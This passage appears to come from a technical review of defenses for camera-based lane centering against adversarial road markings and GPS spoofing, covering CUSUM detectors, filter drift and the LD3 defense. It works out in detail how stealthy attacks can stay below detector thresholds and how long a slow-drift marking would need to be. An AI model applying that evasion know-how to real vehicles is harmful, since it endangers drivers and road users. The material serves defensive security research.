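The detector raises an alarm when $S_i$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, then resets $S_i$ to zero. The residual $r_i$ here is a single number, such as the error in the predicted offset. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) use the same formula in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* to compare detected lanes with a map.

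The allowance $b$ is the amount of error the detector tolerates in each frame, and it must be larger than the average $|r_i|$ in normal driving. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) points out that if $b$ is too small, the sum keeps growing until it reaches the threshold, however high that is. If $b$ is too large, the detector misses persistent errors that matter. Raising the threshold $\tau$ reduces false alarms but delays detection, which gives an attack more time.

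With $b = 0.07$ m, $\tau = 0.45$ m and every residual at 0.17 m, the sum grows by 0.10 m per frame and passes the threshold in the fifth frame, after a quarter of a second. The gate in the example above would accept all five frames. Doubling $\tau$ doubles the delay to ten frames, which is half the time a full-strength attack needs on a highway. An attacker who shifts the lane slowly, keeping every residual below $b$, never triggers an alarm.

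This formula ignores the sign of the residual, so a lane estimate that jitters left and right adds as much to the sum as one that keeps moving left. Schön and colleagues suggest that a two-sided test with signed residuals could remove some false alarms. For lane centering, this means keeping one sum for errors to the left and another for errors to the right. Random errors then largely cancel, which allows a smaller $b$. Errors from an attack still add up, because the attack has to push mostly in one direction to get the car out of its lane.

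CUSUM also estimates when the trouble began, as the last time the sum was zero. Schön and colleagues store recent measurements and, after an alarm, repair their road estimate by rerunning the filter from the estimated start with a better model. A lane monitor could similarly discard everything since the estimated start of an attack and predict the lane from the last estimates before it.

### Tests under attack

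Very little direct evidence exists on how such checks perform under attack. The most relevant test is in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024). In this attack, sunlight passes through holes in a canopy on private land beside the road and forms bright stripes inside the canopy's shadow. Three lane detection networks detected such stripes as lane lines. In simulated drives with openpilot, the attack caused violations up to 100% of the time, and on a real road it made a car fitted with comma's device leave its lane.

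Tracking the lanes over time with a Kalman filter prevented 58.5 to 68.0% of the cases in which the system would have accepted a false lane. The remaining 32.0 to 41.5% got through, probably because the stripes are fixed to the road and so move through the image exactly as paint would. The result is also weak evidence of how well the filter would work against an attacker who adapts to it, because the program that designed the stripes scored them by how much of their area the networks labelled as lane lines and did not account for the tracker. The number of false lanes accepted also does not measure how far a car would have drifted.

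No published study appears to have tested a gate or a camera-only CUSUM against the dirty road patch in a closed loop.

The memory inside openpilot's network is a weaker kind of smoothing, but there is better evidence on it. Openpilot 0.7.0 passes 512 numbers from a middle layer of the network from each frame to the next. Sato and colleagues attacked three versions. Their attack succeeded in 100% of scenarios against version 0.5.9, which has a simple recurrent layer. It succeeded in 90% against version 0.6.6 and 100% against version 0.7.0, which both use a gated recurrent unit, a design that can retain information for longer. The average time to success was between 0.89 and 0.94 seconds for all three versions. Sato and colleagues suspect that 0.6.6 did slightly better because of batch normalization, a layer that rescales the signals inside the network, though other research has found that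 this makes networks less robust.

A gate outside the network sets a fixed limit on how far the lane lines may move. The network's memory sets no such limit, and an attack optimized over whole sequences of frames already accounts for that memory. An adaptive attacker can also include the gate's limit in the optimization, but the bend must then be gentler or slower.

### Alarms in ordinary driving

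Many things besides attacks make lanes change shape. The gap between the lines widens where a lane splits in two and narrows where two lanes merge. Shen and colleagues note that detectors often miss one of the lines in such places or get it wrong. They correct for this with the lane width stored in a map. A system without a map could use the width it has been tracking, but that width is no longer valid where the lane really does widen.

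At roadworks, temporary lines may cross old ones that are still visible, and the correct lane can shift abruptly. Where paint has worn away, the network's detections may jump between a faint line and a crack or a kerb. Software that assumes a flat road places the lines wrongly when the road ahead rises or the car's nose dips under braking, so parallel lines seem to converge or spread apart. The filter has to restart during a deliberate lane change, because the lane centre jumps by a full lane width when the car crosses the line.

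Schön and colleagues are among the few to have counted false alarms on real roads. They used CUSUM to detect when vehicles ahead left their lanes. In 35 minutes of traffic, it made 35 correct detections, missed 3 and raised 27 false alarms (about 46 an hour), mostly in sharp turns. They could accept this rate because a false alarm only made their road estimate slightly less accurate. A lane monitor that alerts the driver would need much higher thresholds.

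It helps to match the response to the strength of the evidence. Ignoring a single frame does almost no harm, so the gate can be fairly strict. An alarm that makes the car slow down or hand over control should require several bad frames in a row.

### When the network outputs a path

If a network outputs only a path, the car can't check lane width or whether the lane lines are parallel. It can still check whether the path bends too sharply for the car's speed, and whether the new path matches the previous one after allowing for the car's motion. But a planned path may change suddenly for good reasons, such as an obstacle, so this comparison must tolerate larger changes than a comparison of successive lane detections. Both comparisons miss a false bend, because it looks consistent as long as the car follows it.

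Some networks predict both the lane lines and a driving path. openpilot 0.7.0 already did so, and steered by a weighted average of the path and the middle of the lane. Comparing these two may reveal an attack, unless the adversarial patch shifts both in the same way.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors for driving models that write out their reasoning before planning a path. The monitors check whether the path matches the reasoning, and they did better with lane information. Claude Opus 5.5 reached an F1 score of 0.61 with only the raw points of the path (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). It reached 0.82 with the path's position relative to the lane, and even a far smaller model given the same information scored 0.71. Many of the false alarms without lane information came from mistaking an ordinary bend for a sideways manoeuvre. These tests involved no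 attacks, but a monitor looking for attacks also has to tell bends from sideways manoeuvres.

A defense can also check the images or the network's output directly for sudden changes. *AD$^2$* trains a detector on pairs of successive frames from three cameras to learn what normal change looks like. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) compares the objects detected in the current frame with those in an earlier one, and flags a possible patch if the output has changed too much. This comparison suits attacks that make a car or pedestrian vanish between two frames. A path that starts to bend as the patch comes into view changes less abruptly, and a detector would have to distinguish that bend from the start of a real curve.

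## Attacks that shift the lane slowly

A gate rejects lane estimates that jump, and CUSUM adds up errors that persist. An attacker who knows about both can try to stay below their thresholds by moving the false lane gradually. Suppose a marking shifts the detected lane sideways at 0.1 m/s. At twenty frames a second, that is 5 mm per frame, far less than a camera's ordinary error. After 7.35 seconds, a car that has stayed in the middle of the detected lane at 20 m/s (45 mph) has travelled 147 m and drifted 0.735 m, enough to touch the line of its real highway lane.

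### Why a tracking filter follows the drift

The simplest tracker predicts that the lane centre will stay where it was. Let $\delta$ be the false shift per frame and $K$ the filter's gain, the fraction of each residual that it adds to its estimate. Each frame adds $\delta$ to the residual, and the filter's correction removes a fraction $K$ of the previous one:

$$r_{k+1} = (1-K)\,r_k + \delta, \qquad \text{which settles at } r = \delta/K.$$

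The standard errors in the earlier gate example, 5 cm for the camera and 3 cm for the prediction, give $K = 0.03^2/(0.03^2+0.05^2) \approx 0.26$, so a drift of 5 mm per frame produces a steady residual of about 1.9 cm. This is well below both the 25 cm shift that the gate accepted and the 7 cm allowance in the CUSUM example, so neither would respond, even by the 147th frame. The residual stays small because the filter compares each new shift with an estimate that has already moved.

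A slow shift produces an even smaller residual if the filter also tracks the lane's direction. A false lane that drifts sideways at 0.1 m/s while the car drives at 20 m/s points 0.005 radians (0.29°) away from the real lane. Once the filter's estimate and the car have both turned by that angle, the residual falls to zero, as it does with a false bend.

A better filter would not solve this, because the camera measures the lane only relative to the car. If the detected lane and the car both move half a metre to the left, every measured offset, angle and width stays the same, so fixed limits on these values also miss the shift. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) concludes that static rules give little or no protection, since an attacker can keep the reported values normal while the real state drifts.

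The car could try to use its own motion as the missing reference. It would remember the lane as it was before the marking and calculate from its speed and yaw rate where that lane should be now. But the error of such a calculation grows with the square of time. At 20 m/s, a yaw rate error of just 0.1° per second puts the calculated position

$$\tfrac{1}{2}v\,\omega\,t^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 20 \times 0.00175 \times 7.35^2 \approx 0.94\ \text{m}$$

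off after 7.35 seconds, and the real road may have curved in the meantime. When Shen and colleagues tried a standard motion model on a recorded drive with many bends, its average error reached 1.08 m within one second. As a detector of false satellite positions, a method based on this model did only slightly better than guessing.

### How far an undetected attack can move the lane

CUSUM does limit such an attack. By definition, $S_i$ is at least $S_{i-1} + |r_i| - b$. Adding this up over $N$ frames from $S_0 = 0$, an attacker who keeps the sum at or below $\tau$ must satisfy

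$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} |r_i| \le \tau + Nb.$$

The attacker can therefore repeat a residual of $b$ indefinitely. A single residual can be as large as $\tau + b$, but it raises the sum to the threshold, so the next one cannot exceed $b$. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues showed that the best attack on CUSUM, for someone who maximizes the false reading at each step, is one residual of $\tau + b$ followed by residuals of $b$.

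The simple tracker moves its estimate by $K r_i$ per frame, so an undetected attack can shift the lane by at most $K(\tau + Nb)$ in $N$ frames. With $b = 0.07$ m, $\tau = 0.45$ m and $K = 0.26$, a shift of 0.735 m takes at least 34 frames, or 1.7 seconds. If the tracker adopted each new measurement ($K = 1$), the minimum would be five frames, and the limits on steering would slow the car's sideways movement more than the check would. A filter that tracks direction weakens the bound further, because its estimate can keep moving with no residual.

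The test therefore limits how fast the lane can move but not how far it can move in total. A smaller $b$ would slow the attack, but with these errors $b$ cannot go below about 4.7 cm, the average residual in normal driving. To limit the distance as well, the test must use a reference that does not move with the false lane, such as a map, so that the residual measures the car's whole deviation.

Real attackers would probably achieve less than the bound. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) says that an attacker needs to know $\tau$, $b$ and the previous value of the sum to stay just below a CUSUM threshold. Someone who puts a marking on a road could find $\tau$ and $b$ in the car's software, but could not track the sum inside each passing car. They would have to leave a margin below the threshold, and a drift of 0.1 m/s leaves a large one.

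A slow drift can make more of the residuals fall on one side of zero. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds a test of whether the signs of the residuals still look random. This test prevents an attacker from pushing steadily in one direction, so the attacker has to offset large residuals with small ones of the opposite sign. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) proposes a similar test but notes that it may not be enough alone, because an attacker can change the size of the residuals while their signs still look random.

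A sign test might just detect the attack if the car uses the simple tracker. With a steady residual of 1.9 cm on top of random errors of 5.8 cm, about 92 of the 147 residuals would have the same sign, compared with 73 or 74 by chance. This difference is three standard deviations, but it takes the whole drift to build up, so the alarm would come as the car reached the line. The test would fail if the car uses a filter that tracks direction, because the residuals would again be centred on zero.

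### Results from water treatment and drones

Researchers have carried out undetected attacks of this kind on other machines. Urbina and colleagues attacked a room-sized water treatment plant. An undetected attack has a detection rate of zero by definition, so they measured how much the attacker could change the water's acidity per minute, and compared this with the average time between false alarms. The same measure would suit lane monitors, with the shift in the perceived lane measured in metres per second.

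In one experiment, the attacker tried to bring the water's pH below 5, where it damages the plant's filters. The attack took less than three minutes when the detector used a linear model of the plant. It still succeeded against the best nonlinear model, but took more than five minutes.

In another attack, the attacker tried to make a tank overflow by reporting a water level that rose more slowly than the real one. A test that judged each reading separately prevented the overflow only when its threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. CUSUM prevented it with one false alarm about every 170 minutes, helped by a limit on the attack's duration, since the plant closed the inlet once the reported level reached a set mark. An adversarial road marking also has a limited length, so slowing the drift may be enough to keep the car in its lane.

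In *Out of Control*, Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019) attacked drones and small rovers whose monitors add up errors over about two seconds. They estimated the monitors' thresholds from five to seven missions, then fed the vehicles false sensor values small enough to stay below them. A real drone ended up 11 m off course on a 50 m flight with one type of monitor and 8 m with another. In simulation, the deviation exceeded 100 m on a 5 km flight. With a much stricter threshold, taken from a different drone, the deviation was only 4 m over 50 m.

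Dash and colleagues suggest varying the threshold with the phase of flight, since a drone's movements are harder to predict when it lands than when it flies steadily. A car could use a strict threshold on straight, well-marked roads and a looser one near merges and roadworks. In *PID-Piper*, Dash, Li and colleagues later used a second form of control to keep attacked vehicles on course. With it, 83% of missions succeeded under attack, compared with 13% for an earlier recovery method. They report that it also limits stealthy attacks.

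In the attacks on the plant and the drones, the attacker changed the sensor readings directly and could adjust them at every step. An attacker using a road marking has much less control, so these results support the principle but are little evidence of how fast a car could drift.

### Length of the marking and time for the driver

A car drifting sideways at speed $u$ takes $d/u$ seconds to move by $d$. If it is driving forward at speed $v$, it covers $vd/u$ metres in that time. The marking has to be roughly this long, though it can be somewhat shorter because the camera picks it up before the car reaches it.

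| Sideways drift | Highway, 0.735 m at 20 m/s | Local road, 0.285 m at 13.4 m/s (30 mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 1.5 s, 29 m | 0.6 s, 8 m |
| 0.3 m/s | 2.5 s, 49 m | 1.0 s, 13 m |
| 0.1 m/s | 7.4 s, 147 m | 2.9 s, 38 m |
| 0.05 m/s | 14.7 s, 294 m | 5.7 s, 76 m |

On a highway, a check that forced the attacker to shift the lane no faster than 0.1 m/s would help considerably even if it never raised an alarm. The marking would have to be 147 m long, about four times as long as the longest dirty road patch that Sato and colleagues tested and about 1.5 times as long as the 96 m patch used in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021). It would be harder to lay unobserved, and road crews would be more likely to find it. The driver would have almost three times the 2.5 seconds that Sato and colleagues allow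 for a reaction. Because the marking's shape is fixed, the driver of a faster car would have less time, only 4.9 seconds at 30 m/s.

The extra time helps more the sooner the driver notices the drift. Of the 2.5 seconds, 1.75 are for recognizing a hazard already in view and 0.75 for starting to act. A hard swerve is obvious at once, but a car whose heading is off by 0.29° looks normal until it is visibly off centre. To have 2.5 seconds left at a drift of 0.1 m/s, the driver must recognize it before the car is 0.485 m off centre on a highway, which someone watching the road could plausibly do. On a local road the limit is 3.5 cm, which no driver could distinguish from the car's normal side-to-side movement. Once the driver reacts, however, a slow drift is easy to correct because the car has very little sideways speed.

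Inattentive drivers may not react even then. Sato and colleagues cite a simulator study of Tesla Autopilot in which 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash that came 6.2 seconds after the system stopped working. The marking may not alert them either. Sato and colleagues also asked 100 people whether they would take control 2.5 seconds before the attack succeeded. For either of the two fainter patterns, fewer than 15% said they would, about as many as for a clean patch. However, the survey used still images of a much shorter marking, and 147 m of dirt might look more suspicious.

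Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, show that having time to react helps a driver little if there is no sign of a problem. They simulated malicious software that altered openpilot's steering, throttle and brake commands while keeping each one within openpilot's safety limits. Of 1,440 drives, 83.4% led to a hazard, such as leaving the lane or following another car too closely, and 99.7% of these hazards came without any alert.

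The simulated driver acted 2.5 seconds after an alert or an abnormal command. In attacks that made the car accelerate, the hazard took five seconds on average to develop, but the driver prevented only one such hazard because the commands were too small for the driver to notice. When the software used larger commands, the driver prevented 83.3% of the acceleration hazards, although braking or swerving often created new ones.

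A real driver might do better, since the simulated driver reacted to commands but not to the car's position in its lane. The study also does not test slow steering. Its steering attacks created hazards in about 1.6 seconds on average, too soon for the driver to prevent any.

### Whether a road marking could do this

No study cited here demonstrates a road marking that makes a car drift slowly out of its lane. The published patches are designed to work quickly. *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version of the attack that took as little as 1.3 seconds. An attack that took seven seconds would count as a failure under the time limit for the dirty road patch. The argument that slow drift could work therefore relies on the equations of the filter and on results from other machines.

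A slow attack may well be harder to carry out. The network would have to output a slightly wrong lane in 147 successive frames instead of about 18, with the real lines in view throughout. It is also unclear whether a marking can produce such a precise error. In the 1:12 scale test by Sato and colleagues, the patch caused steering angles from 20° to 24° under twelve lighting conditions. Variation of a few degrees would ruin a gentle drift, though it makes little difference to a sharp turn.

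If the network found the real lines again after three seconds, the detected lane would jump back by 0.3 m. The gate in the earlier example does not accept a jump that large, so it would reject the correct lane and keep the false one. The same could happen where the marking ends, with the car already close to the line. The car would then steer by the false lane until the filter's rule for dropping an old estimate took effect.

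A marking that shifts the lane slowly might also be detectable from the network's confidence in its lane lines, which openpilot outputs along with the lines. Jiao and colleagues found that this confidence fell sharply as the car approached a dirty road patch but stayed fairly stable in normal driving. This signal does not depend on how fast the lane moves, but they measured it with patches designed to bend the lane strongly, and a gentler pattern might lower confidence less.

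## Comparing detected lanes with a map and the car's position

False markings on the road do not change a map of the real lane. A car that can locate itself on the map can therefore measure how far it has strayed from that lane, even if it drifted slowly.

An HD map stores the position of lane lines to within centimetres or decimetres. Localization, the step that finds the car's position on the map, usually combines satellite positioning with motion sensors. Driverless cars often add lidar, a laser scanner, and match its readings to a stored scan of the surroundings. Comparing detected lanes with the map can be no more reliable than the localization, which an attacker can also target.

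### Turning two measurements into one residual

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving*, start from the car's estimated position and look up the lane segments nearby. They drop a perpendicular from the position onto each segment, keep the segments that the perpendicular meets, and choose the nearest. If the nearest point on the lane's centre line is $(x_c, y_c)$ and the lane runs in direction $\varphi$ there, a car at $(x, y)$ is

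$$D_{\text{map}} = (y - y_c)\cos\varphi - (x - x_c)\sin\varphi$$

to the left of the centre, or to the right if the result is negative.

The camera gives the distance to the left line, $d_l$, and to the right line, $d_r$. With a lane of width $w$, the car's offset from the centre is

$$D_{\text{cam}} = \frac{w}{2} - d_l \qquad \text{or} \qquad D_{\text{cam}} = d_r - \frac{w}{2}.$$

Shen and colleagues use whichever line appears nearer to the car because, where a lane splits, the wrongly detected line is usually the farther one.

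The residual is $r = D_{\text{map}} - D_{\text{cam}}$. If the lane is 3.6 m wide and the camera detects the left line 1.5 m away, the camera places the car 0.30 m to the left of the centre, so $D_{\text{cam}}$ is 0.30 m. If localization places the car 0.05 m to the right of the centre, $D_{\text{map}}$ is −0.05 m and the residual is −0.35 m. A gate or a CUSUM detector then raises an alarm if such residuals are large or persistent enough.

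A dirty road patch makes the detected lane bend ahead of the car, so it helps to compare the detected and mapped lanes there too. The car uses its heading to convert the map's lane into the camera's view, then measures the gap between the two lanes at, for example, 20 and 40 m ahead.

### An error budget

Even without an attack, the two lanes never match exactly. The standard deviation of the residual at distance $d$ ahead is

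$$\sigma(d) = \sqrt{\sigma_p^2 + (d\,\sigma_\psi)^2 + \sigma_m^2 + \sigma_c(d)^2}$$

where $\sigma_p$ is the error in the car's sideways position, $\sigma_\psi$ the error in its heading in radians, $\sigma_m$ the error in the map and $\sigma_c$ the error in lane detection. The formula assumes that these errors are independent.

*Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, 2019) uses the widths of US lanes and vehicles to derive how accurate localization must be. On freeways, the sideways error should stay below 0.20 m, and the heading error below 0.51°, 95% of the time. On local streets, the figures are 0.10 m and 0.17°. For driver-assistance systems, *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Neish and Manning, 2022) gives outer limits of 0.72 m on freeways and 0.33 m on local roads for position, heading and map errors combined.

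Those outer limits are too loose for detecting attacks. An error of 0.72 m is almost as large as the 0.735 m shift that puts a car on a highway lane line, so the check could not distinguish a localization error from a car leaving its lane. *Operational requirements for localization in autonomous vehicles* (2023) criticizes requirements based on road geometry alone as far too restrictive because a car often has spare room beside its lane, but that room does not make the residual more accurate.

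The table gives an error budget for a car traveling at 29 m/s (65 mph) whose localization just meets Reid's 95% figures for freeways. The map and camera errors are illustrative. The alarm threshold allows one false alarm an hour at twenty frames a second, if the errors are Gaussian and independent from frame to frame.

| | Beside the car | 20 m ahead | 40 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position error | 10 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm |
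| Heading error (0.26°) times distance | 0 cm | 9 cm | 18 cm |
| Map error | 5 cm | 5 cm | 5 cm |
| Camera error | 5 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm |
| Combined standard deviation | 12 cm | 18 cm | 29 cm |
| Alarm threshold | 53 cm | 76 cm | 127 cm |
| Alarm before the car reaches the line | 0.2 s | 0.7 s | 1.0 s |

The last row assumes a straight road and a false bend that makes the car accelerate sideways at $a = 1$ m/s². After $t$ seconds the car has strayed by $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$, and its heading is wrong by $at/v$. If the camera still shows the same bend ahead, the residual at distance $d$ is

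$$r(d) = \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 + \frac{at}{v}\,d + \frac{a}{2v^2}\,d^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}a\left(t + \frac{d}{v}\right)^2.$$

This equals the car's deviation after it drives another $d$ metres. Looking 40 m ahead therefore gives an earlier alarm than looking beside the car, even though the threshold at 40 m is more than twice as high.

The difference is even larger on local roads. With Reid's figures for local streets, the threshold beside the car is about 38 cm, but the car reaches the line after moving 28.5 cm sideways, so the alarm comes too late. At 30 mph, a comparison 20 m ahead would detect the same 1 m/s² bend as soon as it appeared, about 0.75 seconds before the car reached the line.

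Real errors are harder to handle than the budget assumes. Satellite positioning and map errors can last for many seconds, so averaging over frames removes camera noise but leaves these errors in place. A standard error of 1 m in position would raise the threshold beside the car above 4.3 m, which is wider than the lane.

A car with such poor localization can still compare the detected lane's curvature with the map's. If a highway bend tightens from straight to a radius of 1 km over 100 m, an error of 5 m along the road changes the expected curvature by only 0.00005 per metre. A sideways error of a metre has almost no effect. This comparison would catch a sharp false bend but not a slow drift, because the false lane in a slow drift can be straight.

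The car's position must also come from something other than the camera's lane lines. Some localization methods match detected lines to the map to find the car's position in its lane. A patch that shifts the detected lines would also shift that position, and the residual between the detected and mapped lanes would stay near zero. Lidar localization seems safe from this. When Shen and colleagues erased the lane markings from recorded lidar scans, or moved them by half a lane, the position error of Baidu's lidar localizer stayed between 6.3 and 6.5 cm.

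### Moving the car's position on the map

Civilian GPS signals have no authentication, so a spoofer can transmit stronger fake signals that make the receiver compute whatever position the attacker chooses. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) cites a basic spoofer that costs $223.

Driverless cars combine satellite positions with lidar and motion sensor data in a Kalman filter, which was supposed to protect them from fake satellite positions. *Drift with Devil* tests the filter from Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. With noise-free synthetic data, no sequence of fake positions moved the filter's position estimate by more than 7.6 cm in ten seconds, because lidar kept correcting it. But with data from a real drive, fake positions could shift the estimate by more than 2 m in 14% of the ten-second windows.

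The difference arises when the filter and the lidar localizer are less certain than usual. The filter then gives the fake satellite position more weight, which moves its estimate. If the estimate moves far enough, the filter's outlier test rejects the correct lidar positions.

An attacker cannot observe these moments directly, so FusionRipper, the attack in *Drift with Devil*, works in two stages from a car that follows the victim. It first shifts the victim's satellite position sideways by a constant distance, such as 0.5 m, until the victim visibly moves about 0.3 m off centre. It then multiplies the shift every second by a factor such as 1.2, so a 0.5 m shift grows to 3.1 m after ten seconds. The victim steers the opposite way to correct for the false shift.

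Given two minutes and the best settings for each drive, FusionRipper could force the car off the road from at least 97% of starting points on each of six recorded drives, and into oncoming traffic from at least 91.3%. Successful attacks took about half a minute on average. On one of the drives, the constant shift alone succeeded in 14.1% of cases and the growing shift alone in 10.1%, while the two together succeeded in 98.0%. These results come from recorded data and simulation, not from spoofing a real driverless car.

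Cheaper localization systems are probably easier to mislead. Shen, Won and colleagues also attacked two general-purpose filters whose errors reached 1.2 and 1.9 m even without an attack. Random fake positions were enough to achieve the off-road goal in more than 95% of cases.

*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) divides the defenses against spoofing into integrity checks in the receiver, analysis of the radio signal, and software that compares satellite positions with other sensors. Recent research has moved toward the software methods, partly because some signal-based methods need special antennas. Slow spoofing remains difficult to detect for the same reason as slow lane drift. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026) explain in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* that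 each satellite reading can look plausible while its disagreement with the car's measured motion gradually grows. They train a network to follow how that disagreement develops over time.

### LD3, a defense that checks the position against the lane

LD3 is the most thoroughly tested comparison of map and camera, and was built to stop FusionRipper. It protects driverless cars that steer by localization, using lane detection to check the car's position. Shen and colleagues, who introduced LD3 in a 2023 paper, chose lane detection because the attack has to move the car within its lane, and a camera measures the car's position there.

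LD3 compares the camera's lane detections with the output of the whole localization filter, which is less noisy than the raw satellite position. An attacker then also depends on moments when the filter is uncertain. LD3 switches off where the map shows no lane lines, such as at intersections. This gap matters little against FusionRipper, because that attack cannot choose where it succeeds, and only 15 of 1,813 recorded attempts reached their goal where there were no lines.

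The detector is a CUSUM with an allowance of $b = 0.6$ m and a threshold of $\tau = 0.1$ m. After an alarm, the car brakes at 4 m/s² and steers toward the centre of its lane. LD3 does not pull over, because a car cannot safely find the roadside without a reliable position estimate. Stopping from 27 m/s, the average speed at the time of the highway alarms, takes about seven seconds, and the car still needs a reference for steering during that time.

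During those seconds LD3 combines both sources in a new Kalman filter, and gives less weight to the one with larger offsets from the lane centre. It adds up the sizes of the recent offsets from localization, $s_L$, and from the camera, $s_C$, then sets

$$f_L = \frac{s_L}{\sqrt{s_L s_C}}, \qquad f_C = \frac{s_C}{\sqrt{s_L s_C}}.$$

LD3 computes each source's uncertainty as a weighted average of this value and the uncertainty the source reports, because an attacker can manipulate the reported uncertainty. If localization's offsets add up to five times the camera's, $f_L$ is 2.24 and $f_C$ is 0.45. To pull the car harder, the attacker must make the offsets larger, which reduces the weight of the attacked source.

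### How LD3 performed

Shen and colleagues applied FusionRipper to recorded Korean drives and ran openpilot's lane detection on the camera images. LD3 detected all 562 attacks and raised no false alarms in normal driving. The average deviation at detection was below 0.5 m on every drive. While the cars were stopping, four highway attacks pushed the car more than 0.7 m off centre, onto the lane line, but every car came to rest inside its lane. The fusion rule was essential, because when the car braked but kept steering by the attacked position, more than 75% of the attacks on one highway drive still reached the attacker's goal of a 1.9 m deviation.

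These figures have a narrow basis, because the 562 attacks come from four recorded drives, with the attack started at many different moments. Shen and colleagues also chose $b$ and $\tau$ to work best on those drives. They had found that localization and camera never differed by as much as 0.6 m in normal driving, so an allowance of 0.6 m guarantees zero false alarms on the same data.

The recorded drives also probably make detection look earlier than it would be in a real drive. A recording cannot show how the car would have responded to the attack, so Shen and colleagues left the localized position shifted to one side and shifted the camera's offset to the other side by the same amount. The residual is then about twice the car's deviation. In a real drive, the controller would bring the localized position back toward the centre, and the residual would be closer to the deviation. This would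 explain why one alarm came at a deviation of only 0.36 m, although $b$ and $\tau$ add up to 0.7 m.

The other tests go some way toward filling these gaps:

- On a 25 km night drive, LD3 detected the attack in all 98 attacked segments and raised no alarm in the 98 normal ones. The attack was a copy of one computed for another drive, because the recording device had no lidar.
- In a simulator with full control of the car, it detected every attack in four scenarios of ten runs each. The average maximum deviation was between 0.43 and 0.69 m, and the car always stopped in its lane. Without a defense it hit barriers, trees or lane dividers, or fell off the road.
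- On a car-sized test vehicle in a parking lot, LD3 kept the average maximum deviation to 0.27 m at 2 m/s and 0.36 m at 4 m/s. Without it, the vehicle strayed more than 2.2 m before someone stopped it by remote control.

Shen and colleagues did not use lane detection in the vehicle test because the software could only locate lines as pixels in the image. Instead, they calculated the lane's position from the map and the car's unattacked position. The test therefore provides evidence for the braking and steering response, but not for the camera's ability to detect an attack.

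Chen and colleagues got weaker results from a similar comparison. They tested three detectors in simulators and on recorded drives, using a satellite positioning error that started tiny and grew exponentially. A CUSUM detector caught 85% of the attacked data after an average delay of 0.9 seconds, but 27% of the data it flagged was normal. A recurrent network trained on normal residuals caught 90% after 0.6 seconds, and only 2% of the data it flagged was normal. Their system compared camera data with satellite positions directly, which probably explains part of the difference from LD3.

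### An attacker who stays below LD3's threshold

Shen and colleagues also calculated the largest deviation that an attacker with full knowledge of the detector and precise control over the localized position could cause without raising an alarm. If the camera is accurate and the CUSUM sum is at zero, this limit is $\tau + b = 0.7$ m for a single frame, or 0.6 m held indefinitely.

Errors in lane detection can increase the deviation that goes undetected, because the two errors add up when the camera happens to be wrong in the direction that helps the attacker. With an average camera error, the undetected deviation reaches 0.82 to 0.99 m, depending on the drive. With a rare error, three standard deviations above the average, it reaches 1.06 and 1.14 m on the two local drives and 1.23 and 1.29 m on the two highway drives.

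All of these are below the paper's attack goals of 1.3 m on local roads and 1.9 m on highways, so Shen and colleagues conclude that LD3 bounds the attack effectively. But a car starts to straddle the line well before that, at about 0.7 m on the recorded highways and at 0.285 m on the narrow local roads that Sato and colleagues assume. So even when LD3 keeps a stealthy attacker from pushing the car entirely off course, the car can still move partly out of its lane.

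Shen and colleagues put the probability of the rare error at 0.3%. At twenty frames a second, this could still mean one error every 17 seconds if the errors were independent. But the attacker would have to know exactly when an error was coming and shift the position at that moment, which few attackers could do from another car.

### The dirty road patch against LD3

In normal driving, a car with LD3 follows its localized position, so a patch cannot steer it directly. The patch first has to make the camera's lane detection disagree with that position enough to set off the alarm. It can then influence the steering while the car brakes.

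To test this, Shen and colleagues took the false lane lines from 40 dirty road patch attacks and averaged the deviations into a single sequence. They replayed it on the camera side during the stop, starting from 0.7 m. The car's maximum deviation averaged 0.08 m and its final deviation 0.02 m, and no car touched a lane line.

The patches were optimized against openpilot, not LD3. An adaptive attacker would try to keep the camera's offsets small enough for the fusion rule to accept them. Averaging 40 attacks may also have hidden the effect of the strongest ones, and a replayed sequence does not respond to the car's movements. The result is good evidence that an ordinary patch has little effect on steering, but weak evidence about a patch optimized against this defense. An attacker may only want to make a driverless car stop in a highway lane with moving traffic, and even an ordinary patch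 could do that.

### When the car steers by camera

A lane-centering system reverses the roles, steering by the detected lane and using the map as the check. The residual is the same, so the same detector can be used, but it needs different settings because a patch succeeds in about a second, while FusionRipper needs about half a minute. With LD3's settings and a comparison beside the car, the alarm would come after the car had drifted roughly 0.6 to 0.7 m, just before it reached the lane line on a highway but well after it crossed the line on a narrow local road. The system would need either a smaller allowance, which requires more accurate localization, or a comparison further ahead.

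LD3's fusion rule carries over less well to attacks on lane detection. A car that closely follows a false lane stays near that lane's centre, so the camera measures small offsets, while the map correctly shows the car off the centre of the real lane. If the offsets average 0.1 m for the camera and 0.5 m for the map, LD3's formula treats the map as five times as uncertain and favours the camera, which is the source under attack. A slow attack on localization could likewise make LD3 favour the attacked source. FusionRipper probably doesn't have this effect, because its shift grows faster than the steering can follow.

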